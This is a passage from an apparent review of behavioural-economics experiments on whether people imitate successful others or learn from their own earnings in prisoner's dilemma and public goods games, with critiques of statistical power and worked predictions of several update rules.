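Grujić and Lenaerts call overall levels of cooperation equivalent with and without earnings shown, but their test of individual players can't establish that. With groups of 80 and 64 players, a difference is significant at the 5 percent level only if the share of players below some level of cooperation differs by at least about 23 percentage points between the groups. A fall in cooperation from 40 to 33 percent could easily go undetected. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that payoff information leaves cooperation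 unchanged.

### Nine sessions and 7,200 decisions

The regressions, by contrast, make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat all 7,200 decisions (144 people making 50 choices each) as independent. Someone who defected in round 20 will probably defect in round 21, and her neighbours will react to her, so the decisions contain much less information than 7,200 independent ones would.

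The effects on cooperation and switching are each about 6.3 times their standard errors. They would stop being significant at the 5 percent level if the standard errors were 3.2 times as large, which would happen if the decisions carried only as much information as about a tenth as many independent ones. That is quite possible for the effect on cooperation. If any two choices by the same player have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the estimate is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 times what the regression assumes, which is just enough to remove significance. This calculation ignores the influence that players in the same session have on each other.

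The effect on switching may need less correction, since each player's gap changes from round to round. But one group of 16 could respond more strongly to gaps than another for reasons unrelated to the display.

A cautious test would estimate the slope separately in each session and compare the nine results. There are 126 ways to divide nine sessions into groups of five and four. The probability that the slope would by chance be steeper in every session with visible earnings than in any session without them is therefore 1/126, or less than 1 percent. Nine sessions can provide good evidence, but only if the two groups differ very consistently.

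### Imitation, emotion or a general shift towards defection

Even if the effect on switching is real, players may not be imitating anyone. The switching regression doesn't include a player's own last action. If seeing earnings made everyone more inclined to defect, perhaps by drawing attention to money, cooperators, who are mostly behind, would switch more often and defectors, who are mostly ahead, less often. The fitted slope would become steeper even though nobody had responded to the size of a gap.

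Grujić and Lenaerts have some evidence against a general inclination to defect, which should have appeared at small gaps in earnings as well as large ones. When they plotted cooperators and defectors separately, the treatments hardly differed at small gaps but clearly differed at large ones. The comparison would be stronger if it also kept the number of cooperating neighbours constant, since a cooperator who is far behind usually has few of them.

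They caution that a player who sees that a neighbour has earned 14 by exploiting her might defect out of anger rather than to match the neighbour's earnings. Because players have only two actions, retaliating against a successful defector and imitating one both mean defecting.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when a defector earns less than a neighbouring cooperator. On this grid, a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 9, while that neighbour earns 15 if their other three neighbours all cooperate. An imitator would switch to cooperation, but a defector acting out of anger would have little reason to. Such cases are probably uncommon when most people defect, so a researcher might have to create them with computer players.

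People who react emotionally could still follow a payoff-difference rule in the sense used here, as long as they compare earnings and tend to end up with the higher earner's action. Whether they are imitating or reacting emotionally matters more in games with many actions. In a public goods game, someone who gave 15 and sees that a groupmate gave 10 and earned more would give 10 if she imitated, but might give nothing if she was angry.

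Grujić and Lenaerts also found that the standard error of cooperation shrank over time when players saw earnings, but stayed roughly constant when they did not. They take this to mean that players with more information explored less. That may be so, but the standard error of a share also shrinks as the share moves away from one half, so the same pattern could appear if cooperation fell further in sessions with visible earnings.

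### Experiments in which everyone saw some earnings

Before this experiment, Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) tested imitation on networks by varying how much detail players saw about earnings. According to Grujić and Lenaerts, some participants saw what each neighbour had earned, while others saw only the average earnings of cooperators and of defectors in their neighbourhood. Kirchkamp and Nagel found no difference between the two treatments.

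That result doesn't show that people ignore earnings, because averages are enough to tell which action did better. Comparing averages can also lead to a different choice than comparing individual earnings. Suppose, with Grujić and Lenaerts' payoffs, that a cooperator has two cooperating neighbours who earned 5 and 20, and two defecting neighbours who earned 14 and 19. The top earner is a cooperator, so a player who follows imitate-the-best keeps cooperating. But the cooperators averaged 12.5 and the defectors 16.5, so a player who compares averages switches to defection. Kirchkamp and Nagel's comparison could therefore distinguish between two ways of using earnings, but not between using earnings and ignoring them.

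Economists have also looked for imitation in Cournot markets, where an experimenter can learn something about the update rule just from how much firms produce. In the three-firm market described earlier, copying the most successful competitor leads each firm to produce 40, while best responses lead to 30. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, people end up defecting whether they copy successful neighbours, work out a best response or learn from their own earnings.

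The results on imitation are mixed. Grujić and Lenaerts cite Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2000) as support for imitation and Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003) as evidence against it. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) compared three treatments that differed in whose success participants could observe. Participants imitated when they saw how well their competitors were doing, but not when they saw how people in other markets were doing. They also imitated more when the difference in profits was larger, which matches the pattern Grujić and Lenaerts found in switching.

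This difference between competitors and outsiders matters for the theories of Vega-Redondo and Schlag, which differ on whom people copy. It also makes imitation a little more plausible among players on a grid, since they play directly against the neighbours they observe. But every participant in Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler's experiment saw somebody's profits, so the experiment had no equivalent of the sessions in which Grujić and Lenaerts hid earnings.

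### What people look at when they can choose

Showing everyone the same numbers tells us little about who looks at them. In van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, participants chose what to see. In the first part of the experiment, held in Groningen, 200 people in groups of five played four games of 20 rounds each. Before each choice, they could pay two points to see up to four items, each either one groupmate's last action or one groupmate's last payoff.

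Four items were enough to see the actions of all four groupmates, or both the actions and payoffs of two. These two combinations made up 86.7 percent of requests. Van den Berg and colleagues use the term "frequency-based learners" for people who chose the first combination and "success-based learners" for those who chose the second.

One of the games was a social dilemma. If p is the share of the whole group that cooperated, the supplement by van den Berg and colleagues gives the payoffs as

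payoff from cooperating = 60p − 20 + noise

payoff from defecting = 60p + noise.

Everyone earns 40 on average if all five cooperate and 0 if nobody does. A cooperator earns 20 less on average than a defector in the same group. But she would gain only 8 by defecting, because she would lose the 12 that her cooperation adds to everyone's payoff, including hers. As in the public goods game, comparing earnings with a groupmate makes defection look more profitable than it is.

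The noise was different for each player and had a standard deviation of 20, as large as the average gap. A cooperator therefore earned more than a defector in about 24 percent of comparisons. Because of the noise, players also could not work out a groupmate's exact earnings from the group's actions, so those who asked for payoffs received new information.

Of the 145 people who requested information in all three games that involved other players, 92 mostly asked for the same type in every game. Of these, 69 were frequency-based learners and 23 success-based. Kovářík and colleagues' participants had also preferred to buy information about actions.

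A month later, van den Berg and colleagues brought back 160 of the participants and sorted them into 16 groups of frequency-based learners, eight groups of success-based learners and eight mixed groups. They presented the games as choices about investments rather than crops, as in the first part, so that people would be less likely to repeat their earlier choices from memory. Preferences were still fairly stable, as the share of a person's requests that were for success information in the first part accounted for 45 percent of the variation in that share in the second.

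Groups of frequency-based learners cooperated more than groups of success-based learners (p = 0.013), and mixed groups were in between. The frequency-based groups also earned more on average, because everyone benefits when cooperation is common. The eight groups of success-based learners had 40 places, but only 23 people had consistently looked for information about success in the first part. These groups must therefore have included people with weaker preferences, which probably made the difference between the groups smaller.

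### Whether information or personality explains the difference

Van den Berg and colleagues did not randomly assign people to a type of information. People who want to know who earned most may already be more competitive, and they might cooperate less whatever they saw.

Van den Berg and colleagues answer that the two types cooperated about equally often in the first round, before anyone had information about the others (36.2 percent among frequency-based learners and 35.0 percent among success-based learners). This supports their case, but the standard errors are 5.4 and 7.6 percentage points, so a real difference of 15 points would be compatible with the data. A competitive person might also cooperate in the first round, hoping that others will follow, and then defect later.

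The responses to information are better evidence. After viewing success information, people were more likely to switch if groupmates who had chosen the other action had earned more, and this effect was equally strong for cooperators and defectors. When the difference was small, they tended to repeat their previous action. This is roughly what a payoff-difference rule with some inertia predicts.

People who viewed frequency information showed the moody pattern. Those who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their groupmates had cooperated. Those who had defected went back to cooperating 35 percent of the time, regardless of how many groupmates had cooperated. People who looked only at actions therefore responded much as players on a grid do, even though they were in groups of five with no network.

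The 35 percent is surprisingly high, though, because participants who had defected and requested no information cooperated next only 16 percent of the time. If the number of cooperators made no difference to those who looked, learning it can't explain why so many of them returned to cooperating. Perhaps people look at others when they are already thinking of changing their minds. Some of the apparent effect of frequency information may therefore come from who asks for it, or when they ask.

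Van den Berg and colleagues also simulated groups of five whose members followed simplified versions of these responses. Simulated players used social information 36 percent of the time, as the participants had. Groups of frequency-based learners again cooperated more. The simulation shows that the fitted responses are large enough to account for the difference between the groups, but it assumes that the 35 percent is a response to information. If it instead reflects indecision, forcing success-based learners to look at frequencies would raise cooperation less than the simulation suggests.

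The next step would be to combine the two designs by measuring what people prefer to look at, then randomly showing them either others' actions or others' earnings. If success-based learners became more cooperative when they could see only actions, that would show that the information affects cooperation, whereas no change would show that the difference in cooperation comes from the people themselves.

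### Common and successful behaviour in public goods games

In the standard public goods game, copying common behaviour and copying successful behaviour can move a player's contribution in opposite directions. In the group that contributed 20, 15, 10 and 5, the player who gave 10 would raise her contribution to about 13.3 if she matched the others' average, and lower it to 5 if she copied the top earner. The player who gave 20 would give less under either rule, so a decline among high contributors is weak evidence of which rule they follow.

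Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West varied what people could learn about others in public goods games (*Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, 2017). Social information never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Cooperation was lowest when people could see how successful individuals had behaved. Burton-Chellew and colleagues concluded that people preferred copying successful individuals, who contributed less, to copying common behaviour.

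This does not necessarily conflict with the higher cooperation among frequency-based learners in Groningen. Van den Berg and colleagues compared two kinds of people who looked at others, and had no groups that saw no information about them. Seeing others' actions may lower cooperation, and seeing their earnings may lower it further.

Burton-Chellew and D'Amico (2021) then tested both what people want to see and what they copy, using a public goods game with standard instructions and 489 participants. Participants mainly wanted to learn from successful behaviour rather than common behaviour, and they learned to contribute less even when they could observe others whose contributions stayed steady. This rules out the common explanation that contributions decline because people simply match what others do, since matching steady contributors should have kept their own contributions up.

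Two features of the Groningen experiment could help explain the disagreement with van den Berg and colleagues about what most people look for. Someone who asked about success learned about only two groupmates instead of four, and noise made each payoff an unreliable guide. A standard public goods game has no noise, so a single comparison between groupmates is enough to show which action earns more. People may reasonably prefer success information when it is accurate and frequency information when it isn't.

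Burton-Chellew and D'Amico think participants wanted to make money but were confused at first, which makes it harder to treat the results as evidence of imitation. A confused player who sees that the lowest contributor earned most may realise how the game works. She then gives less because she understands the payoffs, and would do so even with nobody to copy. In that case, people learn the game from payoff information and then no longer need a payoff-difference rule.

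A successful example from another group could help distinguish copying success from understanding the game. Suppose nobody in a player's own group contributes, and she sees the higher earnings of someone in a fully cooperative group. She would start contributing if she only copied success, but not if she had understood the game.

### Why looking is not the same as copying

We can't tell how people will use information just from the fact that they asked for it. In Kurzban and DeScioli's *Reciprocity in groups information seeking in a public goods game*, participants could look at the lowest, median or highest contribution before making their own. People who followed reciprocal strategies looked for the median, which makes sense if they wanted to match the typical contribution. Altruists had no consistent preference among the three.

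Free riders preferred to see the highest contribution, probably because they wanted to know whether anybody was still giving. They could then judge how much they stood to gain from others, but knowing this wouldn't change what they did. If they had wanted to learn from success, they should have looked at the lowest contribution, since the lowest contributor earns the most.

Preferences for information may also differ between countries. *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* compares Chinese and British participants. The Chinese participants tended to adopt whichever behaviour had earned their peers more, while the British participants tended to cooperate only if enough of their peers did. The proportions of payoff-based and action-based players estimated from students in one city are therefore unlikely to apply everywhere.

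### What people gain from seeing actions alone

Copying other people's actions without knowing what those actions earned can be sensible when those people know something useful. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, studied this with a guessing task instead of a social dilemma. Participants guessed whether an urn held more red or green balls, with six of one colour and four of the other. In each of 20 rounds, they made a guess and then saw a new random draw. They were paid for one round drawn at the end, receiving $20 if their guess was correct and $5 if it was wrong.

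In one treatment, participants saw only their own draws. In another, they also saw the past guesses of the other seven people in their group, but not those people's draws. Nobody saw what anyone had earned. The participants who could see others' guesses did significantly better.

Others' guesses are useful even to a perfectly rational player in the first few rounds. Before her second guess she has seen one draw, which is right 60 percent of the time, so she guesses that colour. The others do the same, so their second guesses reveal their first draws. Before her third guess, she knows seven draws from others and two of her own. The majority colour among these nine draws is correct 73 percent of the time, while her own two draws would still give her only 60 percent.

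After that, guesses become less informative because once everyone relies on the same evidence, a person who repeats the majority guess reveals little about her latest draw. Under Agranov and colleagues' assumptions about rational players, those who see others' guesses are right 90 percent of the time by the last round, compared with 81 percent for those who see only their own draws and more than 99 percent for those who see everyone's draws.

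Agranov and colleagues also found that seeing others' guesses helped participants even when the guesses added no information. In two further treatments, participants saw all the draws in their group, and in one of these they also saw the guesses. Rational players would gain nothing from the guesses, because the draws already contained all the information in them. Yet participants who saw both were right about 5 percent more often, and group members agreed with each other more. When the draws were nearly balanced between the colours, participants made the best guess 79 percent of the time if they saw others' guesses and 73 percent if they didn't. Participants relied on others' guesses mostly in these difficult cases and largely ignored them when the draws clearly favoured one colour.

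The comparison of these last two treatments includes only three sessions without guesses, all online, whereas four of the eight sessions with guesses took place in a laboratory. The online and laboratory sessions with guesses gave very similar results. Agranov and colleagues' standard errors allow for dependence between people in the same session, so their estimates are less likely to overstate the certainty of the result than regressions that treat each decision as independent.

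In the urn task, everyone has the same correct answer and nobody loses if others find it. A groupmate's guess is useful because it summarises what she has seen or worked out. In a public goods game, a groupmate who contributes may have understood the payoffs and decided to be generous, or she may have misunderstood them. Others can use her contribution to judge how much to expect from her, but it is a poor guide to what would earn them the most.

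## What changes when players see their own earnings

Contributions to a public good usually start at around half the endowment and then fall. Players may be reacting to what others gave or learning from what they themselves earned. An experimenter can test these explanations by showing players one kind of information without the other.

### Disappointed cooperators and confused learners

According to the disappointed-cooperators hypothesis, most people understand the game and are willing to give if others do. They care about fairness, so they try to match what they expect their groupmates to give, or to give slightly less. When some groupmates give less than expected, these players lower their expectations and their contributions.

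Fischbacher and Gächter attribute the decline in contributions mainly to people's wish to contribute slightly less than others, rather than to changing beliefs or to differences between selfish and cooperative players. Even in a group with no free riders, contributions that start at 49 percent of the endowment will fall to 21 percent by the ninth round if everyone gives 90 percent of the previous round's average.

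According to the confused-learners hypothesis, most people want to earn money but don't know how. They give at first because they think it might pay, and they give less as they discover that it doesn't. Burton-Chellew explains in PsyPost's *Does behavioral economics show people are altruistic or just confused?* (2015) that mistakes are hard to distinguish from kindness in the standard game, because anyone who fails to maximise her own earnings automatically helps her groupmates.

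### Why ordinary feedback confounds the two

Most experiments show players both what their groupmates gave and what they themselves earned, and the two usually rise and fall together. Suppose a player gives 10 two rounds in a row in the standard game. Her groupmates give a total of 40 in the first round and 25 in the second, so her earnings fall from 30 to 24. If she then gives only 5, she may be responding to her groupmates' lower contributions, or she may have concluded that giving 10 doesn't pay.

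*Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) shows that people can react to their groupmates without knowing that they are in a group. Participants played the black-box game described earlier, but with other people, whose presence was hidden, instead of computers. Nax and colleagues looked at players who had kept their input the same for two rounds, so that any change in their earnings was caused by other players. These players were about 13 percent more likely to change their input after a fall in earnings than after a rise. In an ordinary public goods game, a researcher could easily mistake this for a response to others' contributions.

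### Showing one kind of information at a time

Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information in their Lausanne experiment. The 616 participants formed 154 groups of four, which stayed together for all nine rounds. Everyone could reread the instructions at any time. The groups differed only in what members saw after each round.

| Feedback | Groups | Fall in contributions per round (percentage points) | Groups with a significant decline |
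|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | about 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 | 65% |

Burton-Chellew and Guérin report that contributions fell from 49 to 18 percent of the endowment when players saw only their own payoffs, and from 47 to 29 percent when they saw only others' contributions. The rates of decline differed by 1.7 points a round (95 percent confidence interval 0.60 to 2.73). The two rates themselves are approximate, derived from the reported differences between treatments.

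The most informative comparison is between players who saw only others' contributions and players who also saw payoffs. Seeing payoffs sped up the decline by 1.5 points a round (interval 0.41 to 2.54), or about 12 points over the game. Yet payoffs were redundant for players who fully understood the game, so seeing them should have made no difference to those players.

This is good evidence against the assumption that all players fully understand the game, which researchers often make when they attribute the decline to disappointed cooperators. It is weaker evidence against the idea that players are fair-minded. A fair-minded player who hasn't worked out her earnings may become more resentful when she sees that she made 8 and remembers that she could have kept 20. Displaying earnings may also draw players' attention to money.

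The added payoff information showed players only their own earnings. Some groups saw each member's contribution and could have worked out who earned most, but no participant was shown a groupmate's earnings, so the experiment doesn't test whether people copy high earners. The faster decline therefore supports learning from one's own payoffs, not a payoff-difference rule.

### The uncertain effect of others' contributions

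Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster in groups that saw others' contributions than in groups with no feedback. Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe this effect as negligible, and it was not significant (p = 0.197), but the confidence interval runs from 0.45 points slower to 2.17 points faster. At the upper end, the effect would be larger than the estimated effect of adding payoff information.

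The interval is wide partly because only 21 groups received no feedback. Burton-Chellew and Guérin wanted more groups for the other treatments, and they point out that each player without feedback counts as an independent observation because these players can't influence one another. Even so, judging by the interval's width, the comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least about 1.9 points a round, which is as large as the entire decline among players who saw only others' contributions.

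A second comparison gives a smaller estimate. Among players who saw their own payoffs, contributions fell 0.2 points a round more slowly if they also saw others' contributions, with an interval from 1.33 points slower to 0.95 points faster. But players can work out the others' total contribution from their own payoffs, so both groups had some access to this information. Burton-Chellew and Guérin reply that players who do such calculations would not have reacted to redundant payoffs. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that nobody calculated.

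Contributions also fell in the groups without feedback. Members of these groups never saw their groupmates' choices or their own earnings, so neither disappointment in others nor learning from payoffs can explain the decline. They may have come to understand the game better by thinking about it or rereading the instructions. Some may also have planned to give less towards the end.

### Contributions to computers

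Before the main game, Burton-Chellew and Guérin had each participant make one decision in a group with three computer players that contributed at random. A participant who contributed 10 lost 6. Participants knew that their choice would not affect anyone else's earnings and that no other participant would see it.

When playing with computers, 82 percent of participants contributed something, and the average contribution was 8.2 out of 20, or 41 percent. This is a little below the 47 to 49 percent that participants gave in their first round with people. If contributions to computers are mistakes, most of the cooperation in the first round with people may be mistaken too.

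Participants repeated the test after the main game. The average contribution to computers was between 27 and 35 percent, depending on the treatment, and it fell most among players who had seen their own payoffs. This supports learning over disappointment, since disappointment with human groupmates should not change how a cooperator treats random computer players. But the drop could also reflect greater attention to money carried over from the main game.

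One complication comes from the comprehension question described earlier, which asked whether the contribution that maximises earnings depends on what others give. Among the 463 people who did not answer correctly, 86 percent gave to computers before the game and 77 percent did so after nine rounds of play. Among the 153 who answered correctly, 69 percent gave before and 49 percent after. Misunderstanding predicts giving to computers, but about half of those who answered correctly still gave after playing. They may have known that the best contribution was constant but not that it was zero, or they may have had some reason to give other than confusion. Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge that games with computers can't rule out an urge to help even a computer.

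Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked 568 of the participants about their motives when playing with human groupmates. Fifty-four percent said they wanted to make as much money as possible for themselves, 28 percent wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, 12 percent wanted the group to do well even at their own expense, and 6 percent wanted to make more than others.

### Comparing rules with different amounts of information

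Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, tried to predict when individuals would raise or lower their contributions, rather than comparing averages. They analysed an experiment in which 236 people made 80 decisions each in three versions of the game: a black box, a standard game that showed groupmates' contributions, and an "enhanced" game that also showed groupmates' earnings.

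The three rules tested were directional learning, in which a player keeps making changes that have paid off for her; a rule for players who judge success by how much the others earned; and conditional cooperation.

Directional learning significantly predicted behaviour in all three versions of the game. Conditional cooperation was a significant predictor only in the standard version, and concern for others' earnings was not significant in any. Writing in PsyPost, Burton-Chellew suggests that players in the standard game copied others because they were unsure what to do, and stopped when the enhanced display made the costs of giving clearer.

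That is plausible, but an effect can be significant in one version and not in the other without differing significantly between the two. The standard and enhanced versions had about the same number of decisions (4,640 and 4,800), so a smaller sample doesn't explain the change. Random regrouping every round also gave players less reason to reward cooperative groupmates than fixed groups would have. Directional learning fitted Horita and colleagues' data poorly.

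Nax and colleagues tested broader signs of learning in the same data. In the black box, a player was 12 percent less likely to stick with her input after her earnings fell. Falling earnings also led to larger and more variable changes in input, and made players more likely to return to an earlier input. These patterns persisted when players had full information about the game. This is evidence that people respond to their own earnings even if they don't follow the exact directional rule.

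### What people learn inside a black box

Burton-Chellew and West (2021) asked 216 black-box participants afterwards what the experiment was about. At most five mentioned anything social, while 57 percent wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

Participants first played with one of three boxes. In the first box, groups of three had a marginal return of 0.4, and average inputs fell from 46 to 15 percent of the endowment over 16 rounds. In the other two, which had groups of twelve with the same return and groups of three with a return of 0.8, average inputs ended at just over half. This fits the formula for influence, under which players in the first box have far more control over their earnings.

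In these experiments everyone's learning affected everyone else's earnings, but Burton-Chellew and West's 2022 experiments with computer players suggest that individuals could have learned alone. After 16 rounds in the easiest box, the average input was 3.0 coins with hidden people and 4.7 with computers, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.797).

More time also helped when the marginal return was 0.8. The average final input was 9.4 coins after 16 rounds but 6.2 after 40. When asked for the best number of coins to put in, players gave an average of 8.9 after the short game and 3.5 after the long one. Players had also changed their minds about what paid, so the drop in inputs was probably not due to boredom or a simple habit of putting in less.

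The black-box experiments don't show that people who have read the payoff rules start out as ignorant as black-box players. Burton-Chellew and West call the black box an extreme model for this reason, and use it as a baseline for comparison with ordinary games. In their earlier experiment, average contributions were nearly the same in the black box and the standard game, starting at 40 to 50 percent and falling to about 15 percent. But the same average decline can have different causes, as in the example where players give 90 percent of the last average.

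### Declines across 237 games

If people learn from their own earnings, contributions should fall faster in games where a player's choice has more influence on what she earns. Burton-Chellew and West (2021) tested this prediction with data from 237 published public goods games with 17,940 participants. Contributions started at 49 percent on average and fell by 2.4 points a round. They fell faster in smaller groups and in games with lower marginal returns, as the learning hypothesis predicts. Influence over one's own earnings predicted the rate of decline better than group size and marginal return did separately.

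Simple inequity aversion doesn't predict this pattern, because the gap in earnings between two groupmates doesn't depend on the marginal return or the group size. A player who dislikes that gap should respond to it the same way in every game.

Other fair-minded players may tolerate free riders longer when contributions do more good. A larger group and a higher marginal return each increase the total benefit of a contribution, so with these players, contributions would also decline more slowly. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of this idea, and none fitted as well as the learning model. They also tried every combination of group size, marginal return and round to find a better alternative, but the best one had the same pattern that learning predicts.

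Their case against patient cooperators thus depends on how well the models fit, since both predict changes in the same direction. They also assumed that the shares of conditional cooperators and free riders are the same in every game. This is doubtful because most people in Baader and colleagues' experiments changed strategy at least once when the payoffs varied. If more people cooperate conditionally when high marginal returns make giving cheap, contributions could fall more slowly in those games without any difference in learning.

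In games with a marginal return above 1, giving everything is best for both the player and the group. Yet in ten such games with 255 participants, people initially gave only 66 percent on average. Neither selfishness nor generosity explains why they held back, but confusion does, and so does spite, since a player can still get ahead of her groupmates by giving less.

These games also separate learning from one's own payoffs from copying the top earner. Suppose the marginal return is 1.6 and three players give 20 while the fourth gives 10. The low contributor earns 122 and the others earn 112, but she would have earned 128 by giving 20. Copying the top earner in the group would therefore lower contributions, while learning from one's own payoffs would raise them. Burton-Chellew and West report that contributions tend to rise moderately with experience in such games, which favours learning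 over copying within the group.

### Conditional cooperators who understand the game

The main evidence for conditional cooperation comes from the strategy method, in which people state in advance how they would respond to each possible situation. In the public goods version that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced in 2001, three group members choose their contributions first, and the fourth can make hers depend on their average. Participants don't know which role they will have, so each states a contribution for every possible average from 0 to 20. They receive no feedback between answers and don't have to guess what others will do.

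In three studies by Fischbacher and his co-authors, between 50 and 71 percent of participants gave more when others gave more, while 15 to 30 percent always gave nothing. Sceptics reply that people may give conditionally because the task prompts them to, or because they wrongly think it will earn them more. Burton-Chellew and Guérin note that about half of their participants said the most profitable contribution depends on what others give, and about a quarter said it doesn't. These figures resemble the usual shares of conditional cooperators and free riders. The resemblance alone doesn't show that people's answers match how they contribute, but earlier experiments also found that people gave conditionally when playing with computers.

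Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, designed a test for this kind of confusion. They had 148 people complete the strategy method for the standard game and three others in which a selfish player should give something. In one of the new games, a player who kept k of her 20 units earned

payoff = 1.18k − 0.03k² + 0.4 × total contributions.

Each extra unit a player keeps earns her less than the one before. She earns the most by keeping 13 and giving 7, whatever the others do. If her groupmates give 2 each, she earns 14.72 by matching them and 15.47 by giving 7, which also earns each groupmate 2 more. Only a player who doesn't understand the payoffs, or who wants to hold her groupmates back, would match them.

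Fallucchi and colleagues classified 27 percent of the participants as strong conditional cooperators because their answers in the standard game nearly matched the others' average. In the new games, these participants typically matched the others only when this benefited the group. They switched to the contribution that maximised their own earnings when the others gave very little. Confused players who follow a simple matching rule would not have made this switch, so most of the strong conditional cooperators probably understood the game.

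Another 22 percent were weak conditional cooperators, who gave about half as much as the others did. In two of the new games, their choices did not clearly differ from those of people who maximised their own earnings. The usual figure of 50 percent or more may therefore include many people whose motives are much less certain than those of strong conditional cooperators.

This result is compatible with a small average effect of social information in Lausanne. A random group of four would contain about one strong conditional cooperator, so most of the group's contributions would come from people who follow other rules. But Fallucchi and colleagues' design has no repeated rounds, so it doesn't directly test why contributions fall. Their screen also showed what each unit would earn if the player kept it or gave it away, which may have made the game easier to understand than usual.

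### How many players are confused

Researchers still disagree about how common confusion is. Wang and colleagues (2024) first required all participants to answer a set of control questions correctly, and reported that only 2.5 percent misunderstood the game in one study and 4 percent in another. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 percent of participants in the second study still answered incorrectly when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others give.

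The difference comes largely from the questions. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should give to maximise her earnings if her groupmates gave a total of 30. Someone could correctly answer zero and still think a different total would call for a different contribution. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people also think their choice can influence others within the same round. They cite a study by Fosgaard and colleagues in which about 40 percent of 2,042 participants failed a question similar to Wang and colleagues'.

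Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so they can't show that better instructions explain why they found so little confusion. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study also contributed substantial amounts to computers. The share of confused players is therefore probably higher than 4 percent, but it may be lower than 74 percent, since some people may fail an abstract question and still know that giving nothing earns the most.

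### Changes with longer experience

Contributions could also fall because people's willingness to cooperate changes, even if they understand the game from the start. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, argue that changing beliefs about others can't fully explain the decline. They found that conditional cooperation itself weakens with experience. Burton-Chellew and Guérin take this as support for confused learning, because a stable preference for fairness should not fade as people play. But experience could also weaken a real preference.

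Seeing their own earnings may not only help players discover sooner that cooperation is costly, but also keep some of them from learning to cooperate in the long run. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, gave some participants in a competitive game more information about their own payoffs than others. Participants first used simple rules of thumb and later replaced them with better-adapted ones. Those with more payoff information were less likely to switch to rules that support cooperation, and ended up cooperating less.

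Evidence from lending groups suggests that fatigue may also play a part. William & Mary's *New study shows how and why cooperation declines over time* describes groups whose members cooperated less and less during a loan, then returned to high levels when a new loan began and they were reminded of the consequences of not cooperating. The decline was faster in each new cycle. If members had simply learned that cooperation doesn't pay, the reminders should not have restored it, although a new loan may also have given them a fresh financial reason to cooperate.

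## Predicted cooperation within a single repeated group

Given an update rule, first-round contributions are often enough to predict later ones, at least on average. The next table shows these predictions for the group that contributed 20, 15, 10 and 5 in the standard public goods game and earned 20, 25, 30 and 35. All four members follow the same rule.

| Rule | Contributions in round 2 | Mean in round 2 | Mean in round 9 |
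|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic best response | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitate-the-best | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Give 90% of the last group average | 11.25 each | 11.25 | 5.4 |
| Match the others' average | 10, 11.7, 13.3, 15 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Copy a random groupmate | Depends on chance | 12.5 expected | 12.5 expected |

Under imitate-the-best, the other three players copy the one who gave 5. All four then earn the same, so nobody changes again. If players occasionally experiment, contributions can fall further but can't recover. A player who tries giving nothing earns 26 while her groupmates earn 21, so they copy her. If she tries giving 10 instead, she earns 20 while they earn 25, so she goes back to 5.

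When players copy a random groupmate, one player on average copies each contribution, because each of the other three members picks it with probability one third. The expected total therefore stays at 50, or 12.5 per player. In any single group, however, all members eventually give the same amount, which is equally likely to be 20, 15, 10 or 5. Matching the others' average also preserves the mean, but players above the mean move below it and vice versa, and their contributions get closer together.

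The 90 percent rule multiplies the mean by 0.9 each round, so by round nine it is 12.5 × 0.9⁸, or about 5.4. Imitate-the-best gives a similar result, although players who follow the 90 percent rule never look at earnings.

In the 237 games that Burton-Chellew and West analysed, contributions fell by the equivalent of only about half a unit out of 20 per round. This counts against imitate-the-best, which predicts a collapse in one round, but not against slower forms of copying. Under Schlag's proportional imitation, where small gaps in earnings seldom lead to copying, the expected mean in round two is 11.3, almost the same as under the 90 percent rule. Under the Fermi rule with K = 10, it is 10.6.

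An experimenter could tell proportional imitation from the 90 percent rule by comparing groups with the same average contribution but different spreads. If all four players had given 12, they would all have earned the same, so proportional imitation predicts no change, while the 90 percent rule predicts a fall to 10.8. Under proportional imitation, the expected fall is proportional to the variance of contributions within the group.

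Own-payoff rules need more assumptions to make a prediction. Suppose all four players have an aspiration level of 25 and try a random new contribution whenever they earn less. Only the player who gave 20 earns less than 25, and she can only lower her contribution. Her next contribution averages 9.5, which lowers the group's mean to about 9.9. The player who gave 15 then earns about 21 on average, so she will probably change too. But contributions do not settle at zero, because everyone would then earn only 20 and try a new amount. They could settle at 9 each, which pays 25.4.

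### Comparisons within and between groups

Copying high earners can raise contributions if the high earners are in another group, since members of a fully cooperative group earn 32 each and members of a group where nobody gives earn 20. Rewriting the payoff formula shows why the comparison reverses:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × group's mean contribution.

The last term is the same for everyone in a group, but it varies between groups, and that variation can outweigh the difference in what two people gave. The player who gave 15 in the group above earned 25, while someone in a group where everyone gave 3 earned 21.8.

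If the members of a full-contribution group and a zero-contribution group all copy the highest earner among the eight of them, all eight give 20 in the next round. If one of them then stops giving, she earns the most, so the other seven copy her and give nothing. Comparing individuals across groups can therefore spread cooperation but doesn't protect it from free riders. Comparing group averages would protect it, since the free rider's group earns only 29 on average and the other group earns 32.

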